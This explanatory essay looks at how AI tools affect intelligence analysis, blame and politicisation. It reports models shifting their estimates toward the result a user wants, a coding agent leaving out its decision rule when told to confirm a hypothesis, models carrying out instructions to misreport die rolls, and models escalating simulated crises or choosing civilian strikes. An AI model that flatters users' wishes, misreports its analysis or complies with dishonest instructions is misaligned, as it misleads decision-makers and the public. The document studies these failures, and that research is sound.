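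That detail matters for intelligence work because an agency can easily hold people to the wrong standard. A unit that has to explain why it produced so few targets is accountable, but it is under pressure to work quickly. The result was also less clear with professionals. In the earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the aircraft.

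Skitka's team also compared two-person crews with individuals working alone. The crews missed as many unannounced events and followed wrong automated directions as often. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained analyst may therefore get better at questioning a statement on the screen but not at noticing a document that the search left out.

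In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 experts who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, and a 40-minute training session reduced the bias in both groups.

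Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average. Everyone took the course, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test a second time. The task did not involve AI. Most participants thought they were less biased than average, but these opinions were unrelated to their scores. A supervisor therefore learns very little from an analyst's assurance that she would have noticed a bad answer.

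### When the user asks for a particular result

Even an analyst who checks a model's answer may have influenced it with her question. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured this kind of sycophancy using invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They knew the merger had raised prices by an average of 4.17 percent by the end of the period because they had built the data.

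Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models with three requests. The neutral request asked the model to determine the effect of the merger. The second said that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and the third said that the user wanted to show they had not. Most models answered each request 30 times. Allen and Peterson repeated the whole test with the same data relabelled as shop revenue.

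The better models tended to give larger estimates when the user wanted a rise and smaller ones when the user did not, whereas a reliable analyst would report the same estimate each time. Allen and Peterson measured compliance as the fall in the estimate divided by the neutral estimate. A hypothetical model that found a 4 percent rise when asked neutrally and a 1 percent rise when asked to show no effect would have a compliance of 0.75. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reduced their estimates strongly when asked to show no effect.

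These were among the most accurate models when the request was neutral. A possible reason is that a model able to analyse data in many ways can also find a method that gives the result the user wants. Training may add to the problem if human raters reward answers that match their expectations. Newer models have since replaced all four and may not show the same pattern. An agency that picks a model by its score on neutral questions has not tested whether the model will give the same answer when the user wants a different one.

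Allen and Peterson argue that a model could help a user who says "I want to show" a result by presenting the findings favourably or suggesting other analyses, without changing its estimate. They are replying to the fair objection that such a user has asked for advocacy and the model is only doing its job. Their reply is convincing where the user will treat the number as a finding. A lawyer may want the best case for one side, but an intelligence assessment is supposed to state what the agency believes.

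*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment that ran Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run programs, 20 times on a disputed question about immigration and support for social policy. An instruction to confirm the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported it from 10 to 90 percent but barely changed the underlying estimates. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A reader who saw only the verdict would have been misled, but one who looked at the estimates could have noticed the problem.

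In the same experiment, when the prompt gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, they changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not shift. Human researchers with such views had produced biased results from the same data. An explicit request for a conclusion may therefore distort an agent's analysis more than a hint about the user's politics.

### How country names change an answer

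A model may also favour or disfavour a country without prompting from the user. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of possible war crimes, acts of aggression and other violations of international law, then swapped the countries. For example, Russian forces attack a Ukrainian town in one version, and Ukrainian forces attack a Russian town in the other. The year, the invented place names and all other facts stay the same. They asked seven models to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, and argue for each side.

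Another language model compared each pair of answers on five points, such as loaded wording and the assignment of blame, and scored the pair from 0 (even treatment) to 15. Any two long answers differ a little, so Abboud and colleagues also tested fictional countries and pairs without a salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls. Across 5,600 pairs of prompts, the gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B, an American model, to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese one.

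China and Taiwan had the highest average score, followed by Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and Israel. Governments are especially likely to want analysis of these conflicts. Two Qwen models were particularly uneven on pairs involving China. In more than a fifth of the conflict and tension pairs, the smaller of the two dismissed the scenario as false or implausible for one country but accepted it for the other.

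These prompts supplied the facts and mostly asked for a legal judgement, so the name of the attacker should not have mattered. Treating countries differently can be reasonable in a forecast, since an analyst predicting next month's fighting should not give France and Russia the same odds of invading a neighbour. The researchers tested seven models that anyone can download, and turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may not apply to the commercial or classified systems that agencies use.

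Abboud and colleagues also told the models the user's nationality. The answers often changed, but the net shift in favour of the user's country was small, from 0.03 to 0.12, and statistically significant for only one model. Together with the finding that a researcher's politics did not affect the coding agents, this suggests that models do not flatter users in every way critics fear. Analysts can easily test for country bias by swapping the country names in their question and comparing the answers.

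### Escalation depends on the model and its instructions

Some officials want models to recommend actions as well as describe events. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments that caused alarm. Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of rival nations over 14 simulated days, and all five showed sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was much less likely to escalate than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

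Models also differ in how often they choose to strike civilian targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises with three models. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A procurement officer who picks one of these models for its price or speed would also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how it tends to treat civilians.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could control escalation. They repeated the 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. In some runs they lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. In others they added up to about 50 words to its instructions.

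| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed. But if one sentence can more than halve a model's escalation score, another might well raise it, although they did not test that. An official who wants a forceful option could have an aide add such a sentence, and the president would see only the recommendation. The game also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice.

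All the models in these simulations are now old, so their scores should not guide the choice of a current one. The method is still useful because an agency can run the same crisis through several models with several sets of instructions and give a decision-maker the range of recommendations.

### How a leading question becomes independent support

Suppose a minister suspects that a foreign government is hiding a weapons programme. An analyst asks a model to show that the programme exists, and the model produces a fluent case. The analyst reports the conclusion but not what the model was asked. The minister reads that analysts have found signs of a hidden programme and takes this as support for his suspicion. He mentions it in a speech, another agency files the report, and the next analyst's search tool returns the speech and the report as evidence. The suspicion now appears to have three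 sources, though nobody has learned anything new about the foreign government.

How much a model's answer should change the minister's estimate depends on how likely the model was to give the same answer if his suspicion were false. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the programme exists, and a neutral question produces a "yes" 80 percent of the time if it does and 10 percent of the time if it does not. A "yes" should then raise his estimate to 77 percent. If a leading question produces a "yes" 95 percent and 90 percent of the time in the same two cases, a "yes" should raise his estimate only to 31 percent.

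The 10 and 90 percent figures are based on Claude Code's verdicts in the immigration experiment, and the other figures are invented. In practice the two answers could be worded identically, so a reader who does not know the question cannot tell whether the answer is strong evidence or almost worthless.

The loop can occur without a machine, as the KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack showed. But the KGB's officers in London knew that they doubted their own reports. A model answers in seconds and has no colleagues to whom it could admit that the evidence is weak. The person asking may also not realise that the question is leading, since "What evidence is there that the programme exists?" sounds like a request for facts.

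Leading questions can be legitimate. Analysts often build the strongest case for an unpopular explanation so that colleagues can attack it, and a model can help with that. But it is a mistake to present one side's case as a finding. Analysts can guard against this by keeping the question with the answer and asking for the opposite case as well. If the model produces an equally strong case that the programme does not exist, its support for either conclusion should be treated as very weak evidence.

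### How far the results apply to working analysts

Trained analysts would probably do better than the public on a task like identifying aircraft, since the cadets did and the risk analysts showed less confirmation bias than students. But the aircraft task gave people everything they needed to catch a wrong answer. Real analysts often lack the original document, the language skills or the time to check an answer, and expertise helps less when they have nothing to compare it with. The experiments with cadets and the public also tested only errors of commission, and errors of omission may well be more common in work that starts with a search.

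Evidence from professionals doing their ordinary jobs is less encouraging than the German experiment. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examined financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40 percent more distinct sources and covered more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent, especially when they had a heavy workload. They apparently struggled to combine the extra material. Forecasting company results differs from intelligence work, and the tool was an early one, but both studies found that AI was good at gathering information and less helpful in weighing it.

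Surveys of opinion are a poor substitute for tests of behaviour. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their views matter because they may one day advise presidents. But West Point cadets expressed slightly more trust in AI than the public did and were still much harder to mislead, so the officers' answers may not show how cautious they would be in practice.

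Time pressure and orders from above are probably the largest differences between the laboratory and an agency at war. An experimenter can make a volunteer hurry, but cannot easily reproduce months of night shifts or a superior who has already promised the president an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and that the fault would then lie with senior leaders. None of these experiments tested people under such instructions, so their error rates are weak evidence about units like those in Gaza.

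The findings about models should apply to agencies more directly than the findings about people, because an agency's staff may use the same models as the researchers, or similar ones. But the findings about models also go out of date faster, since a new version released within months can behave differently. Agencies could measure both problems by putting a statement they know is false into a small share of practice drafts and recording who finds it. Airport security services already do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to check that staff are paying attention.

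## Experiments on whether blame moves to the machine

People may accept a machine's answer because they trust it, or because they expect some of the blame to fall on the machine if the answer is wrong. If a leader uses force on bad intelligence and then blames the system, voters might blame him less. He might also feel less responsible himself, and so do things he would otherwise avoid. Or the blame might fall on the analyst or operator closest to the machine, in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a leader can feel innocent and still lose an election, and an analyst can lose her job without the leader gaining anything.

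### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

Leaders shifted blame onto other people long before they had software, and *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured how well delegating a decision does this. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, and each group had 20 points, worth money, to divide. Player A could give everyone five points, or choose an unfair split that gave nine each to A and B and one each to the other two. A could also let B make the choice. One of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

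In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A let B choose | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, in the version with the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A let the die choose | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to a person reduced A's punishment by about 70 percent, and handing it to a die by about 35 percent. Players seem to have expected this, since 56 percent of As delegated to B when somebody could punish them, but only 17 percent did when nobody could. Delegating also earned the most, at 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When people played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and the losers did not learn to punish it more.

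The comparison with the die raises the main question about AI, which is whether people see a program as something like a colleague with its own judgement or as a device the leader chose to use. A program seen as a colleague might take most of the leader's blame, as B did, but if people see it as a device, the leader should keep most of the blame himself. The game differs from an intelligence failure because A and B knew exactly what the unfair split would do, whereas a leader who acts on a false report can say that he did not know.

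### Officials who follow or override advice

An AI system usually advises a leader rather than making the decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether taking advice protects a person from punishment. Sixty people chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and every point they spent took three away from the chooser.

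The Americans spent an average of 5.41 points to punish selfish people who had received no advice, 4.34 to punish those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 to punish those who had ignored advice to be generous. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made almost no difference. The Americans spent 4.33 points to punish selfish people who had followed an AI and 4.35 to punish those who had followed a person.

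The punishers said that selfish people were more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human, but did not punish them more. Many other experiments only ask for opinions, so they can show that people hold a leader responsible but not that those people would do anything about it.

Legal scholars have predicted that judges will have a strong incentive to follow algorithms. If a released defendant commits another crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can cite its score as a defense, while a judge who overrode it has a damaging score on record. Researchers tested this prediction by giving about 2,800 Americans a story in which a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others he followed or overrode the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

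On a 100-point scale, respondents blamed the judge 9 points more if he had followed the algorithm than if he had decided alone, and 6 points more if he had overridden it. The difference between following and overriding was too small to be statistically reliable. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. In a second experiment with about 1,400 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. However, people who trusted experts most blamed the overriding judge about a third more than people who trusted experts least. Some respondents also thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed in his duty to use his own judgement.

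These results conflict with those of Leib and colleagues, who found that ignoring good advice made punishment harsher. One reason may be that the advice in their experiment was a moral appeal. A person who reads a plea for generosity and keeps the money looks worse than one who never read it, whereas a judge who rejects a prediction may just have weighed the evidence differently. Intelligence advice can be a prediction or a moral appeal. People might give a president the benefit of the doubt for ignoring a forecast, but probably not for ignoring a warning that a building he plans to bomb is full of children.

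Other experiments also had mixed results. In one, respondents read stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and health care in which a person's decision suggested bias. They held the person less responsible if an AI had contributed, and human advice had about the same effect. An accusation of bias is about motive, so a machine's involvement may offer a more innocent explanation of the decision. But a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands found that citizens did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when an official did. At best, then, leaders seem to reduce their blame modestly by citing an AI system, and about as much as they would by citing a human adviser.

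### Military mistakes, and how people divide the blame

Experiments on military accidents give the excuse a little more support, though mainly for the operator. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans about mistakes that killed civilians. The more independently the machine worked, the less respondents blamed the human drone operator. This does not show that they would also have excused the president who sent the drone.

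*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany that used a military scenario. Respondents held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans, and they rated the machine's own responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. The public evidently blames machines, and no court can punish anyone for the share of the blame that people assign to a program.

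The words officials use for a machine may affect how much people blame it. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a University of Essex summary of research by Rael Dawtry and colleagues, reports that people blamed even simple factory machines more when the researchers called them "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". A government could therefore call a system autonomous after an accident to protect its operators, or play down its autonomy beforehand to reassure people that humans were in control. The Israeli military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" may reassure the public about machines choosing targets, but it also leaves the analysts with more of the blame for mistakes.

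When a survey lets people blame the developer, they assign it much of the blame. Participants in an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed the developer more than the user (average score 62) or the AI system (59). How they divided the blame depended strongly on how the scenario described the AI's role. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. A government may therefore find it more useful to blame a contractor than the contractor's software, because a company can pay compensation and lose a contract. But a company can also defend itself, as Palantir did after Minab.

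Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that an AI system's ability to explain its decisions did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users, so agencies should not expect explanations from the software to settle who gets the blame. When people considered how harmful or unfair a decision was, they blamed the designers and users more, but their judgments of the system changed little or not at all.

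None of these experiments presented the full chain of people who could be blamed for an intelligence failure, from the analyst and contractor to the commander and president. Respondents who saw only an operator and a drone could not say whether a general should resign. The results are therefore better evidence of how people compare a human with a machine than of how they would treat a leader several steps removed from the failure.

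### Vague goals and dishonest results

A leader could behave worse when using a machine even if the public always blamed him in full. For *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Anyone who rolled a one and reported a six earned five extra cents. Some participants reported their own rolls. The others had a program report for them, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it.

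| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. The likely explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as liars. They have to spell out the lie if they instruct a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but if they turn a dial towards profit, they can leave the program to work out how to make it and tell themselves and others that they never asked it to cheat.

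Leaders who want a particular answer could benefit from the same vagueness. A minister who orders an analyst to write that a country has nuclear weapons, whatever the evidence, has to use words that the analyst could later repeat to an inquiry. He could instead have an aide set a search tool to miss as few threats as possible, or ask a model for the most persuasive case. Both requests are legitimate in some circumstances, and neither contains a false statement about the country. Like the participants who used the dial, the Israeli unit that lowered Lavender's threshold only had to choose a number.

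The comparison is limited because leaders have always been able to give vague orders to people, and the experiment did not test what happens when a person receives the dial's instructions. It also fits chatbots less well than adjustable programs, because people give chatbots written instructions. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die task, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and the share was about the same whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, however, participants intended slightly more dishonesty when instructing a machine. On average, they meant the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent.

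The recipients of the instructions made the larger difference. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, depending on the task, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four and may refuse more often. Explicitly prohibiting the model from misreporting the rolls reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did, but a leader who wants a convenient answer has no reason to add that prohibition. Intelligence agencies have sometimes depended on analysts who objected, as a few did over Curveball, and a leader who can get the draft from a model has less need to ask such people.

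There is good evidence that people behave less honestly when they can give a machine a vague goal, but much weaker evidence about how they feel while doing it. The experiments do not show that delegating made participants feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions in all their main experiments and found no clear pattern. In earlier work that Leib and colleagues cite, people who received advice felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether it came from an AI or a human. *Don't blame me* (2026) asked people who were supervising a system how responsible they were for its decisions. Their answers differed sharply depending on whether their support software offered one possible action or several, but two options had much the same effect as six, which suggests that having any alternative is what matters.

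### The person beside the machine

Several experiments support part of the moral crumple zone argument. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues told people about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The team made a serious mistake, and nothing in the story showed whose fault it was. Respondents divided 100 points of responsibility between the two partners, giving the employee about 65 points if the partner was an AI and 51 if it was a colleague. The result was similar when the mistake was a trivial filing error.

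Respondents who imagined that they were the employee also accepted between 7 and 10 more points of responsibility when their partner was an AI. This contradicts the idea that people automatically use a machine as an excuse. But in the first of the four studies, those paired with an AI gave themselves an average of 48 points out of 100, which left slightly more than half of the responsibility with the machine. They also knew that the story was invented and that admitting fault would have no consequences for them.

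Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect largely to autonomy. Respondents thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, so they expected the human to have taken charge. This may explain the apparent conflict with Zwald and colleagues, whose respondents blamed the operator less as the machine became more independent. People seem to blame the person working with a machine more when the machine looks like a tool than when it looks like an agent. Experiments on cars with shared control fit this pattern, since people blamed the machine less when both it and the human driver had made an error. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also cites an experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

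The bank experiments did not let respondents assign points to the bank's managers or the company that built the AI, so they do not test who escapes blame, which is the most important part of Elish's argument. Respondents also had to divide a fixed number of points, so any they took from the AI went to the employee. In the judge experiment, respondents could blame each party separately, which may be why blaming the algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge.

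An experiment without AI comes closer to the position of a powerless subordinate. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, changed the Zurich game so that once the first player delegated, the second could choose only between two unfair splits. The second player was still punished more, and the first player less, than when the first player made an unfair choice directly. This did not happen when the second player could only start a random draw. A small, useless choice may therefore be riskier for an analyst than no choice. If she has to pick the better of two machine drafts that she has no time to check, people can punish her for that decision.

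Together, these results make it plausible that the lowest-ranking human gets extra blame, but nobody has yet shown this in an experiment with a full chain of command.

### A leader's incentive to follow the machine

Suppose a leader cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the chance that the advice he gets is wrong, *F* the blame for following wrong advice, and *O* the blame for overriding right advice. Following the advice is safer when *p* × *F* is less than (1 − *p*) × *O*, or when *p* is less than *O* ÷ (*F* + *O*).

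If both mistakes bring equal blame, he should follow the advice unless it is more likely wrong than right. This rule is also best for everyone else if both mistakes do equal harm. If overriding brings more blame, he has a reason to follow advice he believes is probably wrong. The table applies the formula to the experiments, counting delegation in the Zurich game as following and making the unfair choice oneself as overriding.

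| Experiment | Blame for following (*F*) | Blame for overriding (*O*) | Safer to follow until the chance of error reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge and the algorithm | About equal | About equal | About 50% |
| Leib and colleagues, AI advice | 4.33 | 6.03 | 58% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | 2.98 | 4.64 | 61% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, person | 1.31 | 4.27 | 77% |

These percentages are only illustrations, since most of the experiments measured punishment for selfishness rather than honest error. Still, they suggest that public opinion alone gives a leader only a mild incentive to obey a machine and a much stronger one to let another person decide. Similarly, Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms.

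The incentive grows if one kind of mistake is easier to hide. A strike on the wrong house may never become known, but an attack by a militant whom the leader declined to strike will be obvious. If only half of the wrong strikes became known, the 58 percent in the table would rise to 74 percent. Expectations also affect the incentive. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80 percent of respondents said that a drone pilot should attack a terrorist compound even at the risk of killing a child. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling such a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A human who refuses a strike that others expect may therefore be blamed more than one who carries it out.

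The reaction of superiors matters most for junior officers. Under the pressure for more targets that some of Lavender's users described, an officer could expect trouble for rejecting names and very little for approving a wrong one. In the formula, *F* is then close to zero, and approving a target is safer for the officer almost regardless of how likely the machine is to be wrong.

Behaviour outside the laboratory suggests that such incentives have some effect. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges expected part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If so, they may have misjudged the public, given the results of the probation experiment, but officials act on the blame they expect. The Israeli soldiers in the experiment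 that Schneier reproduces showed that people do not always follow the incentive.

Agencies can change these incentives more easily than they can change public opinion. If an officer has to write a justification only when he rejects a recommendation, approving it is less work and less risky. Requiring him to also give reasons for approving, and to list the evidence he looked at, would remove part of that advantage. An inquiry could then examine his reasons and evidence as well as his signature.

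## AI analysis in US intelligence agencies under political pressure

American intelligence agencies are giving their analysts AI tools while the administration is dismissing people whose work it calls politicized. A leader who wants a particular answer could have a model draft it without involving a colleague who might object, but the tools can also record the request. Whether they make politicization easier or harder therefore depends largely on who controls them and who can read the records.

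### What the agencies have adopted

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis software to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with professional standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

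Descriptions of that first report became bolder as the story spread. A Politico article, reprinted by Simple News Channel as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no human had been involved. None of these articles states what the report was about, who read it, or whether an analyst checked it before it went out.

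Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But drafting key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, is a large part of the thinking, an objection Liberty Nation News also raised. An analyst who starts with the AI's conclusion also cannot commit to her own first, and committing first was one of the few steps that reduced reliance on wrong advice in experiments.

DiMolfetta reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who has defended rapid adoption of AI, says the agency will correct course as it goes. It can do so only if staff feel safe reporting problems. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe has also reorganised the offices that buy and run the CIA's technology.

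In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to give the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, including on classified networks. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfect models. Only a small fraction of these staff are trained in intelligence analysis, but any of them could now produce a document that looks like an intelligence assessment.

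### The dismissals and the reasons given for them

The best-documented case concerns the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write assessments on behalf of all the agencies. In March 2025 President Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua. The council concluded in April that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. FBI analysts partly dissented because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members reach the United States.

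The New York Times later published emails showing that Joe Kent, an aide to then Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked the council to rework its assessment so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. The final version kept the main conclusion. The government released it in early May in response to a freedom of information request, and about a week later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

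Gabbard's office said the dismissals were necessary "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Former intelligence leaders replied that the two lost their jobs because the council had refused "a nakedly political request". *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, by Tompkins, a federal intelligence official, presents both statements without taking a side. The critics have the stronger case on the public evidence, because the emails show an attempt to protect officials from an unwelcome finding, and the office's stated reason does not identify any error in the assessment.

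In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. Trump said the first attack killed 11 members of Tren de Aragua. When he announced it, he again said that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, controlled the gang, a claim the National Intelligence Council had rejected.

In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of politicizing intelligence, mishandling information or breaking professional standards. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, writes in *Purged by Tweet* of learning this from a friend who had seen Gabbard's post on social media. In *Clearance as Retribution*, Burgess calls the allegations vague and the revocations political revenge. Both articles come from The Steady State, an organisation of former national security officials, many of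 whom are critical of the administration.

Curlee lost her White House post in 2025. In PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence*, she said that experts were being driven out for who they are, as in her case, or for what they say. By July 2026 she was arguing that the firings had taught intelligence staff that only silence would protect their jobs. The same month, Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* cited a report in The Atlantic that CIA employees believed pressure from the top had undermined the agency.

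The administration also argues more broadly that the agencies were already political. In July 2025 Ratcliffe released a review of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the American election. He said that agency leaders at the time had created a "politically charged environment" that led to unusual procedures. The assessment's main author replied that nobody had interfered with its findings on Russia. More recently, the Washington Examiner's *The intelligence community fails on Iran* accused the council of leaking, for political reasons, its view that war would not change Iran's regime. Officials may well leak an assessment for political reasons, but that does not show it was wrong.

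Tompkins compares politicization to inflation because people's expectations can help cause both. Readers who expect biased intelligence have an excuse to dismiss any report they dislike. They may also see an AI system as a neutral replacement for analysts they distrust. The experiments with swapped country names give little support to Liberty Nation News's suggestion that an algorithm could remove political bias.

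### How AI could help a leader get the answer he wants

A leader can influence AI analysis in advance by choosing which models agencies use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a July 2025 order to stop federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applied a similar ban to national security. It also required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allowed temporary exceptions.

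The memorandum does not define ideological bias, and a company could reasonably wonder whether a model that contradicts the president's claims about Venezuela would count as biased. There is no public evidence that the administration has rejected a model because of its intelligence conclusions. The administration's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although Hegseth also called the company "woke".

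Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers. This is a sensible precaution, since no supplier should be able to switch off a tool that soldiers depend on. But with several suppliers, an official can also ask several models the same question and keep the answer he prefers.

Instructions and sources offer more room for influence. Most systems let an administrator write standing instructions that apply to every request, and the analyst may never see them. An official could also decide which files the model searches. If he left out the reports of a sceptical agency, the model might summarise the remaining files accurately and still give a misleading answer. A leader could also just keep asking. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10 percent of runs when nobody had asked it to. If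 each attempt is independent, an official who wants that answer has these chances of getting it at least once:

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one supporting answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

After 20 attempts, the official could pass on one supporting answer and delete the 18 or 19 that contradict it, without anyone writing a false sentence or a leading question. If he did ask leading questions, he would probably need far fewer attempts because of the model's sycophancy.

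In the Venezuelan case, Kent could not get a different answer just by asking again. The council's analysts kept their conclusion, his emails became evidence, and Congress and the press learned from the dismissals that something was wrong. Analysts who object, resign or lose their jobs alert others to a problem in a way that deleting an AI system's answer does not. Replacing analysts with AI therefore seems more dangerous than giving them an unreliable tool.

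Leaders might also bypass the briefers who bring them intelligence and ask a chatbot instead. In the interview behind The Steady State's *The Intelligence You Don't See*, Curlee described the briefer as the final step in delivering intelligence to the reader. A briefer can see that a vice president has mistaken "possible" for "probable" and correct him, but a chatbot receives only what he types.

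AI-generated analysis would be most useful to a leader who needs a document that legislators, allies or judges will accept as the agencies' own view. The Bush administration needed such a document in 2002. AI matters less to a leader who doesn't care what the agencies think. Trump, for example, contradicted them about Iran and Venezuela without using AI.

### How AI could make distortion harder

AI can also help analysts who want to resist pressure. The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes a long-standing method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, practical on a much larger scale. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst looks for evidence that is hard to reconcile with one of them.

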